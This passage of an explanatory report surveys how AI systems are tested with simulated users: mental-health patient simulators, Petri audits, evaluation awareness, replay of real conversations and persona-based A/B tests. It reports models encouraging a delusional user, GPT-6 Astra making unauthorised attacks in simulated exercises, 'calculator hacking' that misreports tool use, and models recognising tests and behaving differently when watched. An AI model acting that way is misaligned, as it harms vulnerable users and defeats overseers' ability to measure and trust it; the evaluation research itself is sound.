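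The personas were nevertheless very consistent. For 30% of the combinations of question, model and patient description, the answer was identical in every run. In a second experiment, five of the models had a neutral conversation of nine exchanges and filled in the questionnaire after the third, sixth and ninth. From the third exchange to the ninth, four models' scores rose by 0.08 to 0.22 points and the fifth's fell slightly. This drift, mostly towards greater severity, was much smaller than the initial gap between the personas' scores and the real ones. A developer who checked only for consistency would therefore have approved most of the personas.

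Longer patient descriptions hardly helped, as the amount of detail explained only 1% of the variation in scores, compared with 49% for the choice of model. The simulated patients also exaggerated in conversation. Three models that read only the transcripts rated them about as severely as they rated themselves. But the study did not have clinicians or actors play the same patients, and people might exaggerate too.

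In the example with 100 conversations, a simulator that turned half of the mild cases into severe ones would raise the failure rate from 14% to 32%. Exaggeration could also make a model look safer if the model recognises obvious illness but misses hints. *Lost in Delusion* (2026) found an effect of this kind. When simulated users were only mildly distressed, adding a delusion made the tested models more likely to intervene. Researchers therefore cannot assume a test with severely ill users gives a cautious estimate.

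### SimAI: a network behind the user

Li, Narang and colleagues (2026), in *SimAI*, tried to make simulated users more realistic by modelling how a person's thoughts, feelings and actions affect one another. One model, the Observer, turns a description of a patient into a network of events, thoughts, emotions, behaviours and bodily sensations, with arrows showing which of these trigger or reinforce others. One example is Victoria, a 23-year-old who has been in a car accident. The accident made her think she was in danger, the thought causes fear, and the fear leads her to avoid travel and miss work.

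A second model, the Actor, writes Victoria's messages. It receives the whole network, but the software marks 1% to 16% of the links as hidden at first, because patients do not notice or mention everything. A question about driving might then lead Victoria to reveal a link she had not mentioned.

To train the Actor, the researchers had it talk to a model playing a therapist, several times for each patient. The Observer then read each transcript and tried to reconstruct the network from it. Each conversation received the score

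*s* = sim(*N*′, *N*),

the similarity between the reconstructed network *N*′ and the original *N*. Training made conversations with higher scores more likely. A conversation in which Victoria explains that she has stopped taking the bus because she panics would score higher than one in which she only says she feels bad. Because the score does not depend on particular wording, she can express the same fear in many ways.

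Li and colleagues acknowledge that this score measures consistency with the network, not whether the network describes what drives a real person. Language models also produced much of the training material. The researchers started with 516 published psychotherapy cases, which GPT-5 expanded into 3,096 profiles, and the Actor first learned from 423 conversations between two models.

Thirty mental health professionals and trainees then each described a patient and interviewed four simulators playing that patient. SimAI received the highest average ratings for authenticity (4.60 out of 5) and for resembling real people who seek help (4.47). It scored lower for staying in its role, with 3.87 compared with 4.47 for the best alternative. However, none of the 30 described a patient with psychosis. They also interviewed the simulated patients in the role of therapist, and a person may write quite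 differently to a chatbot they believe is conscious than to a therapist.

### The test on AI-associated psychosis

Li and colleagues used SimAI to play 42 vulnerable users in long conversations with GPT-4o, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. They used prefilling, which means giving the tested model an existing conversation to continue. In one conversation, the user describes an inner "watcher" that no longer needs the "character", meaning the user's body and ordinary self. One model praised this reasoning and told the user to "take that step".

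Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest average risk score and the highest safety score. GPT-4o had the highest risk score, and Gemini 3 Pro was in between. The test can therefore distinguish between models, and the worst replies would be unacceptable whoever received them. But Li and colleagues say their safety estimates depend on how realistic the simulator is. They leave it to future work to test whether the results hold when experts play the users or in data from real conversations.

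SimAI produced more varied patients than the three simulators it was compared with, and GPT-5 judged that the patients matched their descriptions well. But SimAI's patients could still all be too ill, which is the fault Haase and colleagues found in the eating disorder study. Researchers could check this without recruiting new patients by giving SimAI the same five case descriptions and comparing the simulated patients' scores with the real patients' scores.

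### False alarms and missed failures

Tests with simulated vulnerable users can produce false alarms, in which a model fails in a conversation that no real person would have. They can also miss harm to real people when no simulated user brings out the behavior that causes it.

False alarms in testing can harm users. If a developer responds to them by making a model more cautious than necessary, the model may treat ordinary sadness as an emergency. In *Lost in Delusion*, Claude Haiku 4.5 stayed safe by responding more clinically, but it was also more dismissive than GPT-5.5. A lonely person who receives a helpline number instead of an answer may stop asking for help.

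Missed failures are more dangerous because the developer may release the model. One likely cause is that simulated therapy clients, like the simulated customers in τ-bench, are too open and cooperative. *Comparing Human Role-Players and LLM-Simulated Clients in Online Counselling Training* (2026) found that simulated clients described their problems sooner than people playing clients did. According to *PatientAct* (2026), they also resolve deep problems in a single session, which makes AI therapists look better than they are. Virtually all real clients resist to some degree, according to *Beyond Compliance* (2026). A model that responds well to an open statement about suicide may miss a hint from a client who is holding back.

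Existing conversations can help detect both errors without exposing anyone to new risk. Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, analysed 391,562 messages from 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots. Users or their relatives supplied the logs, and an ethics board approved the collection. One user got a ritual text from the chatbot that was supposed to preserve its personality, then pasted it into new conversations to bring "her" back, which someone writing personas might never think to include. Only 69 messages, about one in 5,700, expressed suicidal thoughts, whereas a typical simulated test reaches a crisis within a few turns.

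To check for false alarms, clinicians could read simulated messages mixed with donated ones, without knowing which are which, and mark those they find implausible. If a message similar to a simulated one appears in the logs, the simulated situation is clearly possible. Finding no similar message is only weak evidence that the situation is unrealistic, because 19 people are a small sample. A pattern that affects one in ten harmed users has a 13.5% chance (0.9¹⁹) of appearing in none of the 19, and one that affects one in twenty has a 38% chance.

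*DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on 589 donated conversation histories from 18 harmed users. After the model answers a message, the software leaves its reply out of the history and moves on to the next real message. Every tested model still showed some of the behaviours associated with delusions, though less often than the chatbots in the original conversations. Longer histories also made some failures more common. When a user expressed suicidal thoughts, the rate at which models failed to discourage self-harm rose from 30.0% to 41.1% when they also received 350 earlier messages. This is better evidence than AnthroBench's that conversation length itself affects how models behave.

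However, the replayed user cannot react to the new model. A safer reply might have calmed the person down, but the next message was written in reply to the old chatbot. GPT-4o showed delusion-related behaviour in 50.3% of its new replies, compared with 86.2% of the original ones, most of which it had probably written itself. Part of this fall is regression to the mean, because the researchers had picked conversations that went badly. Another part may arise because the replay leaves out features of the original app, such as memory of earlier chats.

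Privacy limits the use of this method on long conversations, where it would be most useful because these harms seem to develop there. Moore and colleagues restricted their main test to about 20 messages at a time because they could not reliably remove identifying details from longer histories. They tested longer histories separately but did not release that data, so other teams cannot repeat that part of the experiment.

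Companies have far more conversations than researchers can collect from volunteers. Moore and colleagues recommend that companies share anonymised reports of harm with independent researchers, including borderline cases that ended without known harm. Borderline cases would help with both errors, because researchers cannot tell from harmed users' logs alone how often similar conversations end well. The reports could also reveal failures that no simulated user had provoked, and developers could then add those situations to later simulations.

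A trial with people can also be ethical if it tests a change that researchers expect to protect them. Researchers could recruit consenting adults who already use a companion app and give half of them, chosen at random, a version with an added safeguard. Clinicians would monitor both groups and stop the trial if either got worse. The trial could measure changes in loneliness or false beliefs without giving anyone a more dangerous model than the one they already use.

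## Safety audits by AI developers: invented users and replayed conversations

Donated chat logs reveal harm only after it has happened. Developers want to find a new model's bad behaviour before release, in every kind of use. The model might mishandle a vulnerable user, lie about its work or help someone commit a crime. To look for such behaviour, developers can have a language model play users in invented scenarios, or take conversations that people had with an older model and have the new model write the next reply.

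### Petri: from an idea to a score

Anthropic launched Petri, a free tool for running invented scenarios, in October 2025. A researcher writes a *seed*, an instruction describing what to test. A model called the auditor turns the seed into a scenario and plays the user. A judge model then scores the transcript for behaviours such as deception, flattery and cooperation with harmful requests.

Suppose the bicycle shop wants to know whether its assistant admits mistakes. The seed might be "See what the assistant does after it has refunded the wrong customer." The auditor writes the shop's instructions for the assistant, invents a refund tool, and then writes as the customer with the broken helmet. When the assistant uses the tool, the auditor makes up the output, which in τ-bench would come from a real database. The output says that the money has gone to another customer with the same surname.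 Then, as the customer, the auditor asks whether the refund is on its way, and the judge model scores whether the assistant tells the truth.

The auditor can adapt to the tested model's replies. According to *Petri*, an unofficial guide to the tool, the auditor can also rewind a conversation and try a different direction. Rewinding makes failures easier to find, but it also makes it harder to estimate how often they would occur in ordinary use. Suppose the tested model has a 5% chance of lying each time a customer asks about a refund. A real customer would probably ask once, but if the auditor plays the customer and rewinds until it has asked four times, the chance of at least one lie is 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 19%.

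The first demonstration used 111 seeds and 14 models, which makes 1,554 combinations. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic’s AI safety tool Petri uses autonomous agents to study model behavior* (2025) reported problems with all 14, including Anthropic's own Claude Sonnet 4.5. This is not surprising after 111 attempts to provoke a failure in each model, because a model that misbehaved in only 3% of them would have a 97% chance of misbehaving at least once. The share of seeds on which a model fails is more informative, but it depends on which scenarios the researchers chose to write, so a 10% failure rate in Petri does not mean that 10% of the public's conversations will go wrong.

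According to The Rundown AI, Anthropic has used Petri to assess every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5, and Meridian Labs now maintains it. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) used Petri to test OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release, as described in *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026). Petri simulated a whole cybersecurity exercise, including everything the model could attack. GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks more often than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5. AISI had switched off the filters that normally block such activity, so the result shows what the model attempts, not what the released product would allow.

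This is a good use of an invented scenario. AISI knew the situation could arise because other AI systems had recently attacked real outside targets during similar exercises, and it could not responsibly have repeated the experiment on real companies.

OpenAI also tests its models with simulated users and publishes the results in system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) and *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), an update from October, both include mental health tests with "adversarial user simulations", in which the simulated user tries to make the model fail. These tests measure how well a model holds up under pressure, so a developer can't use them to estimate how often it will fail with ordinary users.

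### When the model recognises the test

All these audits assume that the tested model treats an invented user as it would treat a person. *Evaluation awareness*, a model's recognition that it is being tested, can break this assumption. It matters less in a maths exam, because knowing that a problem is a test does not solve it. But in a safety audit, a model that recognises the test could be truthful there and still lie to real users. The writing style of simulated users may reveal that they are AI, as GPT-4o's did to an AI detector in the UserLM study.

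*'I think you're testing me'* (Nolan, 2025) reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 often recognised tests. The model told researchers, "I'd prefer if we were just honest about what's happening."

The effect on a test result depends on how often the model recognises the test and how much its behaviour then changes. If it recognises a share *a* of the test conversations, fails at a rate *f*ₐ in those and at a rate *f*ᵤ in the others, the test measures

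failure rate = *a* × *f*ₐ + (1 − *a*) × *f*ᵤ.

Suppose a model recognises 40% of the conversations as tests and behaves perfectly in them, but fails in 10% of the rest. The measured failure rate is 6%, although real users in the same situations would see failures about 10% of the time. Leaving out the recognised conversations would not reliably correct this, because they may be the most extreme scenarios, where the model would have failed most often if it had not recognised the test. The audit can also overstate the failure rate, because a model that takes a scenario for a game might do things it would not do to real people.

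In OpenAI's study *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) measured evaluation awareness in three ways. They asked a separate copy of the model whether each finished transcript was a test or real use. They also had one monitor search the tested model's written reasoning for statements that it was being tested, and another look for *metagaming*, which OpenAI defines as reasoning about matters such as how the model will be graded or rewarded. The table compares GPT-5.2's behaviour in conversations with real users and in older kinds of test.

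| Measure | Conversations with people | Older kinds of test |
|---|---|---|
| Separate copy classifies the transcript as a test | 5.4% | 98.9–100% |
| Model's reasoning mentions being tested | 0.018% | 1.2–26.8% (alignment tests only) |
| Metagaming | 0.12% | 0.84–76.0% |

The first measure shows whether a model can identify a test when asked, and the second whether it mentions this unprompted. The share of tests that a model recognises is probably somewhere between the two, since it may recognise a test without writing that down. The real conversations that the separate copy mistook for tests were often from people trying out the model's abilities or asking for help with schoolwork.

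These figures do not measure how recognisable Petri's invented users are. The older tests consisted of exam questions, programming tasks and scenarios that tempt a model to misbehave, with no separate group of simulated chats. The separate copy relied largely on obvious clues in the format, such as an exam-style question or a request for a file called "solution.py". A simulated chat can lack those clues but contain others, such as an unusually patient customer. Researchers could measure how recognisable the invented users are by mixing Petri transcripts with real conversations and repeating the classification.

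Recognising a test does not prove that a model changed its behaviour, but Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) write in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* that such awareness has already influenced the results of some alignment tests.

The rates for newer models have gone up and down. Forkast reports that Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, found that GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned being in an alignment test in 16% of samples, compared with 43% for a preliminary version of GPT-5.5. Forkast also reports that GPT-6 Astra showed evaluation awareness in 41.1% of samples when set to reason at length. According to Transformer, Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour in its tests of GPT-6 Astra "do not provide substantial evidence" for or against the model's alignment.

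GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a commentary on OpenAI's system card, Mowshowitz (2026) infers that without a change of course, future models in the series will always know when they are in a test. The figures don't fully support this inference, since Apollo's rate fell by more than half between GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. However, the fall offers little reassurance, because a model can mention tests less often and still recognise them.

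Evaluation awareness weakens a reassuring result more than an alarming one. In AISI's exercise, GPT-6 Astra had instructions to complete a cybersecurity evaluation, and it made unauthorised attacks anyway. The remaining doubt is whether the model believed the targets were real.

Developers have responded by making invented conversations more realistic. In Petri 2.0, a classifier checks each of the auditor's turns for realism, and Anthropic also revised the seeds by hand. Anthropic used similar classifiers in its internal audits of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. It expects greater realism to also reduce models' unspoken awareness of being tested, but has no concrete evidence yet of how much. The classifier is itself a prompted language model, so it may accept the long, cooperative messages that language models tend to write when they play users.

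### Replaying real conversations

Williams and colleagues used messages that people had already sent, so they did not need to invent believable users. They picked messages at random from recent ChatGPT conversations, deleted the old model's reply and everything after it, and had the new model write its own reply. In the bicycle shop, the new assistant might receive last month's message from a customer who wanted to return a helmet after 40 days, along with any earlier messages in that conversation.

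Judge models checked each new reply for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, including prohibited sexual content and lies about the use of tools. If X is the new model and Y the old one, the forecast for each behaviour is

*r*(X → Y) = share of X's replies to conversations from Y that show the behaviour.

After X was released, the researchers ran the same judges on its real conversations to measure the actual rate, *r*(X). The random sample makes this comparison possible. DelusionEval also replays real conversations, but they come from users who reported harm, so its failure rates do not apply to users in general.

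The study covered about 1.3 million conversations from four releases, GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, between August 2025 and March 2026. For GPT-5.4, the researchers fixed their forecasts before looking at the actual rates, although they had improved the software after the model's release. The forecasts for earlier releases were retrospective.

Replay also allowed a fairer test of evaluation awareness. When GPT-5.2 answered replayed conversations, its rates on all three measures were within a factor of 2.6 of those in real use. This is encouraging, but GPT-5.2 was continuing its own earlier conversations, so the comparison does not show whether a new model would notice that a different model had written the earlier replies.

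### How accurate the forecasts were

Williams and colleagues measured the error as a ratio:

error = max(forecast / actual, actual / forecast).

A forecast of 10 cases per 100,000 conversations is off by a factor of two whether the actual rate is 5 or 20. Most forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the actual rate. Across 60 combinations of behaviour and release, forecasts and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. This is weaker evidence of accuracy than it seems, because the behaviours differ widely in frequency, so a forecaster who knew only which ones were common would also get a high correlation.

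OpenAI's standard safety tests include difficult prompts taken from real conversations in which earlier models had misbehaved. For GPT-5.4, replay predicted the rate better than these prompts did for six of the nine behaviours that both covered (*p* = 0.047). It did not clearly beat the simplest forecast, that every rate would stay the same as with the previous model. Replay was closer for 11 of 20 behaviours, but its average score was no better (*p* = 0.66).

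Replay worked best on behaviours whose rates changed substantially. When a rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5, replay predicted the direction correctly 84% of the time. On the behaviours that the difficult prompts also covered, replay was right 92% of the time, while the prompts were right 54% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. For GPT-5.4, replay beat the no-change forecast on 8 of the 11 behaviours that changed this much, but on only 3 of the 9 that did not. However, a developer does not know before release which behaviours will change this much.

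The largest error was for *calculator hacking*, in which a model uses its web browser to do a calculation and then behaves as if it had searched for information. Replay predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations with GPT-5.4, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high.

To find the source of such errors, the researchers had GPT-5.4 replay its own conversations after release. Because the model and conversations matched real use, any remaining difference from the real rates had to come from the test software. The software was the main cause of the largest errors. If it had reproduced real conditions perfectly, the largest error would have been about 2.5. The researchers mainly blame a mismatch between the software that generated the replies and the software ChatGPT uses, and they have since fixed it.

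The rates also change after release. The rate of a typical behaviour varied more while a single model was in use than from one model to the next, although changes to ChatGPT's instructions may explain some of this. Williams and colleagues suggest using the most recent conversations for future forecasts.

Even a perfect forecast would predict only how often the judge model flags a behaviour, which can differ from how often the behaviour occurs. Suppose a behaviour occurs in 35 of 100,000 replies, and the judge also wrongly flags 0.1% of the other replies. It would flag about 135 replies, roughly 100 of them by mistake. Because the same judge grades replies before and after release, the predicted and measured rates could agree closely and both be almost four times too high. OpenAI had validated its judges for earlier system cards, but only careful reading of flagged replies can rule out this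 error for rare behaviours.

### Privacy, missing reactions and new uses

OpenAI analysed only conversations from users who allow it to use their data for improving models, after software had removed identifying details. It also excluded temporary chats, business accounts and, for technical reasons, conversations with attached files. Both the forecasts and the actual rates come from this filtered traffic, so the study does not show how well replay predicts behaviour in other conversations. As on Arena, the most sensitive conversations are probably underrepresented.

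Outside researchers have no access to these conversations. Williams and colleagues therefore repeated the forecasts with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, the public collection behind several models trained to imitate users. The average error rose from 1.75 to 2.44. The WildChat forecasts were right 63.9% of the time about which of two models would misbehave less. This is better than chance but too unreliable for choosing between models. WildChat might also work less well for models from companies other than OpenAI, because its conversations are with ChatGPT.

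As in DelusionEval, the replayed user cannot react to the new reply. If the new assistant asks what is wrong with the helmet, the test ends without showing whether the customer would have answered or got the refund. Replay is therefore better suited to measuring behaviour that a judge can see in one reply, such as a lie, than success at a task. Williams and colleagues simulated further turns in early experiments and found that this did not meaningfully improve their forecasts. That is plausible for the behaviours they counted, but it may not hold for harms that build up. A model that is warmer than its predecessor might change how people write to it over several weeks, which a replay would not show.

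Old conversations also contain little about new uses. If the bicycle shop's old assistant could only answer questions, its logs do not show how customers will behave once the new one can issue refunds. Williams and colleagues warn that their results come from a series of similar models and do not establish that replay works after a model's abilities change greatly.

Models that use tools are harder to test, because a coding agent may run hundreds of commands whose results depend on the state of files and services at the time. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could also cause the damage that the test is meant to predict. The researchers therefore had another model simulate the tools when they replayed about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI employees had used Codex, the company's coding agent. They gave the simulating model the original session, a copy of the code from that moment,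 examples of past results and read-only access to network services.

A judge model then had to tell a real continuation from a simulated one. It mistook the simulated one for the real one 11.6% of the time without these aids and 49.5% of the time with all of them, when guessing would give 50%. The simulators of search engine users showed that passing such a check does not guarantee accurate results. For replayed conversations, there is also some direct evidence of accuracy, because GPT-5.4 misbehaved at similar rates in its own replayed sessions and in the real ones. OpenAI has since included a forecast from internal Codex sessions in the GPT-6 Astra system card.

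### Choosing between invented and replayed users

| | Invented users | Replayed users |
|---|---|---|
| Realism | Depends on the simulator and the scenario | Real messages, written in reply to an older model |
| Reaction to the new model | Yes, but from a simulator | None |
| A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations | Researchers can create the situation if they think of it | About a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of a million |
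| Failures nobody has thought of | Only if the auditor happens to provoke one | Found if they are common enough and the judge notices them |
| Rate after release | Cannot be read from the results | Usually within a factor of two to five |
| Main cost | Long conversations between models | A supply of real conversations, privacy protection and a great many verdicts |

Invented users are much cheaper for a small team. Anthropic says a researcher can test an idea in Petri with only minutes of hands-on work. Replay needs just one new reply per conversation, but if a separate judge checks each reply for each of 20 behaviours, 100,000 replies require two million verdicts. A company that already has the conversations and the computing power can repeat the replay for every release without writing new scenarios.

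Replay could also cover rare failures more efficiently. Williams and colleagues propose sampling more of the conversations in which misbehaviour is likely, then correcting for the oversampling when calculating the overall rate. This works only if the logs contain such conversations. They probably don't contain a first attempt at a new kind of cyberattack, so a scenario like AISI's is the better choice for testing that.

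Developers can use what one method finds to guide the other. According to Williams and colleagues, an audit of replayed conversations would have revealed calculator hacking before GPT-5.1 came out. A researcher could write a Petri seed based on that behavior and vary the sums, the tools and the user's instructions to learn what triggers it. When Petri turns up a dangerous reply to an invented user, the developer can search its logs for similar requests and replay those. If there are none, the failure may still be worth fixing, but the developer has no basis for estimating how often it will happen.

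## Simulated experiments: personas in place of test participants

Companies usually choose between two versions of a product by running an A/B test, a live comparison with real customers. Each user gets one version at random, which makes the two groups alike on average, so a difference between them that is too large to be chance must come from the versions.

A simulated experiment gives the two versions to personas instead of people. In AgentA/B, 1,000 agents shopped on versions of Amazon's website with different designs. *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing* (Persson, Schultzberg and Ankargren, 2026) notes that the agents' results were in the same direction as people's, although the agents explored the site differently. Companies also survey personas to predict how customers will respond to a product. Simile, which sells surveys of AI "twins" of consumers, raised $200 million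 in July 2026 at a valuation of $2 billion, according to Dina's *Simile raises $200M to survey AI ‘twins’ of real consumers* (2026).

### How researchers build a population

The simplest personas are short lists of demographic facts. A researcher draws combinations of age, sex, education and region from census tables, in proportion to how often they occur, and writes each combination into the simulator's instructions. Drawing each trait separately would make unlikely combinations, such as retired 25-year-olds, too common. Drawing whole combinations gives the simulated population the right demographic mix, but a description such as "a 52-year-old woman with a degree" leaves out most of what determines a person's opinions, so the language model has to fill in the rest.

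Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, replaced much of this guesswork with interviews. An AI interviewer talked to 1,052 Americans for about two hours each, and the researchers gave each transcript to a language model, which then answered surveys as that person. People do not always repeat their own answers, so the participants took the surveys again two weeks later. The researchers calculated

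normalised accuracy = agent's agreement with the participant / participant's agreement with their own earlier answers.

On the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, the agents matched about 69% of participants' answers, and participants matched about 81% of their own when they retook the survey. The agents' normalised accuracy of 85% is the ratio of these two figures, not the share of answers they got right. Agents given only a participant's demographic facts scored 71% on this measure, so the interviews helped considerably, but they took two hours per participant. The agents also predicted choices in economic games less well than survey answers.

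Agents built from interviews may be less accurate about new products. Wang and Siu (2026), in *Interview-Informed Generative Agents for Product Discovery*, interviewed office workers about their work and built an agent for each. The distribution of the agents' opinions on new AI product ideas roughly matched that of the workers, but individual agents did not reproduce the opinions of the people they represented.

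A language model given only a person's demographics may predict their survey answers no better than a simple table. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) compared four models with a table of the most common answers among real people with similar demographics. On ten questions from the General Social Survey, the table was right 59% of the time, and no model beat it. On 16 questions from the World Values Survey, which covered 63 countries, the table was right about 39% of the time and the models 17–28%.

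The models were better at predicting the distribution of answers across a whole population, especially when they gave a probability for each option instead of choosing one. A company that needs only an overall percentage may therefore get better results by asking for probabilities than by having each persona pick an answer.

### Why billions of personas add little

Persona Hub has a billion personas generated from web text, and MatrAIx's *Simulating the World with 8.3 Billion Persona Agents* advertises one for roughly every person on Earth, with 1,290 possible attributes. The same team's demonstration, *PersonaEval* (Liu, Wen and colleagues, 2026), used 50 personas per application from another collection, and a single model, Claude Haiku 4.5, simulated all of them. The team left comparison with real users to future work.

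Hut and Masoero (2026), in *Can AI Agents Simulate A/B Test Outcomes?*, explain what a larger population can improve. They split the error of a simulated experiment into two parts:

error = (simulator's effect − people's effect) + (estimate − simulator's effect),

where the simulator's effect is the result the experiment would give if every relevant persona took part. Adding personas reduces only the part in the second bracket.

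Suppose a new assistant raises the share of satisfied customers by 2 percentage points among real customers, but by 5 points among simulated ones because the simulator overstates the improvement. With 1,000 personas per version, the estimate might be 5 points with a margin of error of 4, a range that includes the true figure. With a million per version, the margin shrinks to about 0.1 points, and the range no longer includes the true figure.

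Adding personas covers more situations, but it does not provide more independent evidence about how people would react. Real customers each have their own history with bicycles, shops and refunds, while the same model determines how every persona's description affects its answers. If the model wrongly associates older customers with a dislike of chatbots, every older persona will repeat that mistake.

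### What 240 simulated players found

Personas can be useful for collecting ideas even if they cannot predict percentages. Liu, Sabour and colleagues (2025), in *Free Lunch for User Experience*, used them to test prototypes of video game characters that talk freely with the player. The researchers took 2,900 personas from Persona Hub and had GPT-4o complete two personality questionnaires as each one. GPT-4o tended to avoid unflattering traits. The personas' average openness to experience was 4.69 out of 5, so the researchers had to count any persona below 4.69 as less open.

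They then selected 240 agents with a balanced mix of playing styles. Each agent talked to eight characters, commented on the experience throughout and gave an interview at the end. For comparison, ten local students and 20 people recruited online each talked to one character.

The researchers sorted the agents' comments into 11 insights, one of which was that longer conversations tended to go in circles. About six of the insights also appeared, at least in part, in the local students' feedback. A revised version of the study reports that the agents' coverage of human findings levelled off near 90%, and that 12.8 agents matched one locally recruited person.

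"Matching" here refers to how many useful findings a group produces. It doesn't mean that the average rating from 12.8 agents predicts a person's rating, or that agents and people agree on which problem is most serious. False alarms also don't lower coverage, so a panel that flagged everything as a problem would score well.

The ratio also doesn't mean that 1,280 agents can replace 100 people, because adding agents doesn't help find problems that no agent can notice. Suppose all agents miss the same 10% of the problems people find, and each agent has a 10% chance of mentioning each of the rest. Ten agents would then find 0.9 × (1 − 0.9¹⁰) = 59% of the problems, 30 would find 86%, and 3,000 would find 90%. The missing 10% could include problems the agents had no way to experience. In this study, people played through a web page while the agents received everything as text, so the agents could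 not have noticed a badly placed button.

*Logarithmic Scores, Power-Law Discoveries* (2026) found similar diminishing returns with simulated judges. In panels of up to four, each judge contributed an average of 4.7 new issues, but as the panel grew from 16 to 32, each added judge contributed only 2.0. Of 43 people who did the same tasks and read some of the judges' notes, 41% said the AI had found issues they had missed, and 19% said they had found issues the AI had missed. This suggests that simulated panels can find issues that people miss, although a plausible complaint may also persuade readers of a problem that never bothered them.

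### When the treatment changes the user

An A/B test needs the two versions to face the same kinds of people. In *The Illusion of Intervention*, Lin, Yun and colleagues (2026) argue that simulated experiments can fail to meet this requirement even when both versions get identical personas. In their example, a simulator plays "a 30-year-old man" in a comparison of two health coaches. If one coach talks about exercise in technical terms, the simulator may infer that the man is a serious athlete. If the other speaks more generally, it may play someone less active. A real man would have the same training history whichever coach he met. Lin and colleagues call this change in the simulated person *user drift*.

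Suppose the bicycle shop compares a technical assistant with a plain-spoken one. Half of its customers are keen cyclists, and 60% of them are satisfied whichever assistant they use. The other half are casual cyclists, and 80% of them are satisfied with either. The choice of assistant therefore doesn't affect satisfaction. But the simulator plays a keen cyclist in 80% of conversations with the technical assistant and in only 30% with the plain-spoken one.

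| | Satisfied with technical assistant | Satisfied with plain-spoken assistant | Apparent difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real customers | 70% | 70% | 0 points |
| Simulated customers | 0.8 × 60 + 0.2 × 80 = 64% | 0.3 × 60 + 0.7 × 80 = 74% | 10 points |

The plain-spoken assistant seems better because it gets customers who are easier to please. Drift can also hide a real difference. If the plain-spoken assistant's satisfaction rate were 10 percentage points lower in each group, the simulation would give 64% for both assistants.

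In general, if *L* is the persona, *A* the version, *Y* the outcome and *x* the traits that the persona leaves open, the simulation measures

E[*Y* | *A*, *L*] = Σₓ E[*Y* | *A*, *x*, *L*] × *P*(*x* | *A*, *L*).

In a randomised experiment with people, the last term would be *P*(*x* | *L*), because the version cannot change who the participants are. The simulated result is *confounded*, meaning it mixes the effect of the version with differences between the users. The same would happen if customers chose their own assistant and the keen cyclists preferred the technical one.

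To detect drift, Lin and colleagues ask the simulated users about something the version cannot have changed, such as their race. Statisticians call this a *negative control outcome*. The shop could ask whether the customer owned a racing bike before the conversation. If all the keen cyclists say yes and all the casual ones say no, the answers will be 80% yes with one assistant and 30% with the other. The total variation distance between the two sets of answers is 50 points, which reveals the drift.

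To reduce this false difference, the researchers ask simulated users in both groups about further traits, pick one of the answers at random, add it to the persona and restart both conversations. If the shop's personas specified whether the customer is a keen cyclist, both assistants would face the same mix of customers, with 55% keen cyclists (the average of 80% and 30%). Both would satisfy 69% of customers, so the difference would disappear, although the simulated population would still contain slightly too many keen cyclists.

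Lin and colleagues tested the method on survey questions that followed a leading statement, and on conversations with an assistant that praised or criticised a book or film. Most of their experiments used 100 personas with 30 runs each. They found drift in most models. Adding traits consistently reduced it in the survey, but had mixed results in the conversations. In several models, adding general facts such as region, income and education at first made the survey drift worse. Facts closely related to the experiment worked better, so the shop should specify cycling experience before marital status.

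Some of the measured drift comes from chance. If yes and no are equally likely answers, two sets of 30 runs will differ by about 10 percentage points on average even without drift. More detailed personas also make answers more predictable, which reduces these chance differences, so part of the improvement may not be a reduction in drift. But as the researchers added traits, the estimated effects also changed and then stabilized, which supports their explanation. They did not run the same experiments with people, so a stable estimate could still be wrong.

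### Correcting predictions with past experiments

A language model can also react more or less strongly to a change than people do. Spotify's *When Can LLMs Replace Humans in A/B Tests?* examined this with the Upworthy Research Archive, a public collection of thousands of A/B tests of news headlines. GPT-4o-mini predicted how often a typical reader would click on each headline. The effect in its raw predictions was only 39% as large as the effect on real readers, as if it had predicted an increase of 0.39 percentage points when the real one was 1 point.

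A developer can use past experiments to correct such errors, a process called *calibration*. Persson and colleagues, who developed the method at Spotify, define the calibration function as

μ(*x*, *y*\*) = E[*Y* | *X* = *x*, *Y*\* = *y*\*],

where *Y*\* is the model's prediction, *X* describes the user and *Y* is what the user did. The developer learns μ from experiments with people, runs a new experiment on the model alone, converts each prediction with μ, and compares the averages for the two versions.

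A straight-line conversion was too simple for the Upworthy data and missed the human result by 3.8 standard errors. Two machine learning methods that were more flexible differed from it by no more than would be expected from chance. Spotify also recommends averaging several predictions for each user, because random variation in a single prediction tends to make the calibrated effect too small.

Calibration depends on two conditions. The first, *surrogacy*, requires the model's prediction to capture everything about the change that affects people's behaviour. Suppose the new version of a page uses a typeface that is hard to read on a phone, but the model receives only the text. It will make the same prediction for both versions, so no calibration function can recover the difference in how people respond to them.

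*Comparability* requires the relationship between predictions and behaviour to stay the same. A headline style that used to attract readers may annoy them once every site has copied it. The model's prediction might not change, but the calibration function would now convert it into the wrong click rate. Replacing or updating the model can also change the relationship.

Developers can check surrogacy on past experiments by testing whether the calibrated predictions match people's average results for each version. To check it for a new change, they have to test that change on people. A developer who calibrates on headlines and then tests a new price has little reason to expect the same correction to work. Upworthy was an unusually favourable case, with short texts, one simple outcome and thousands of similar experiments. Some of the results may also have been in the model's training data.

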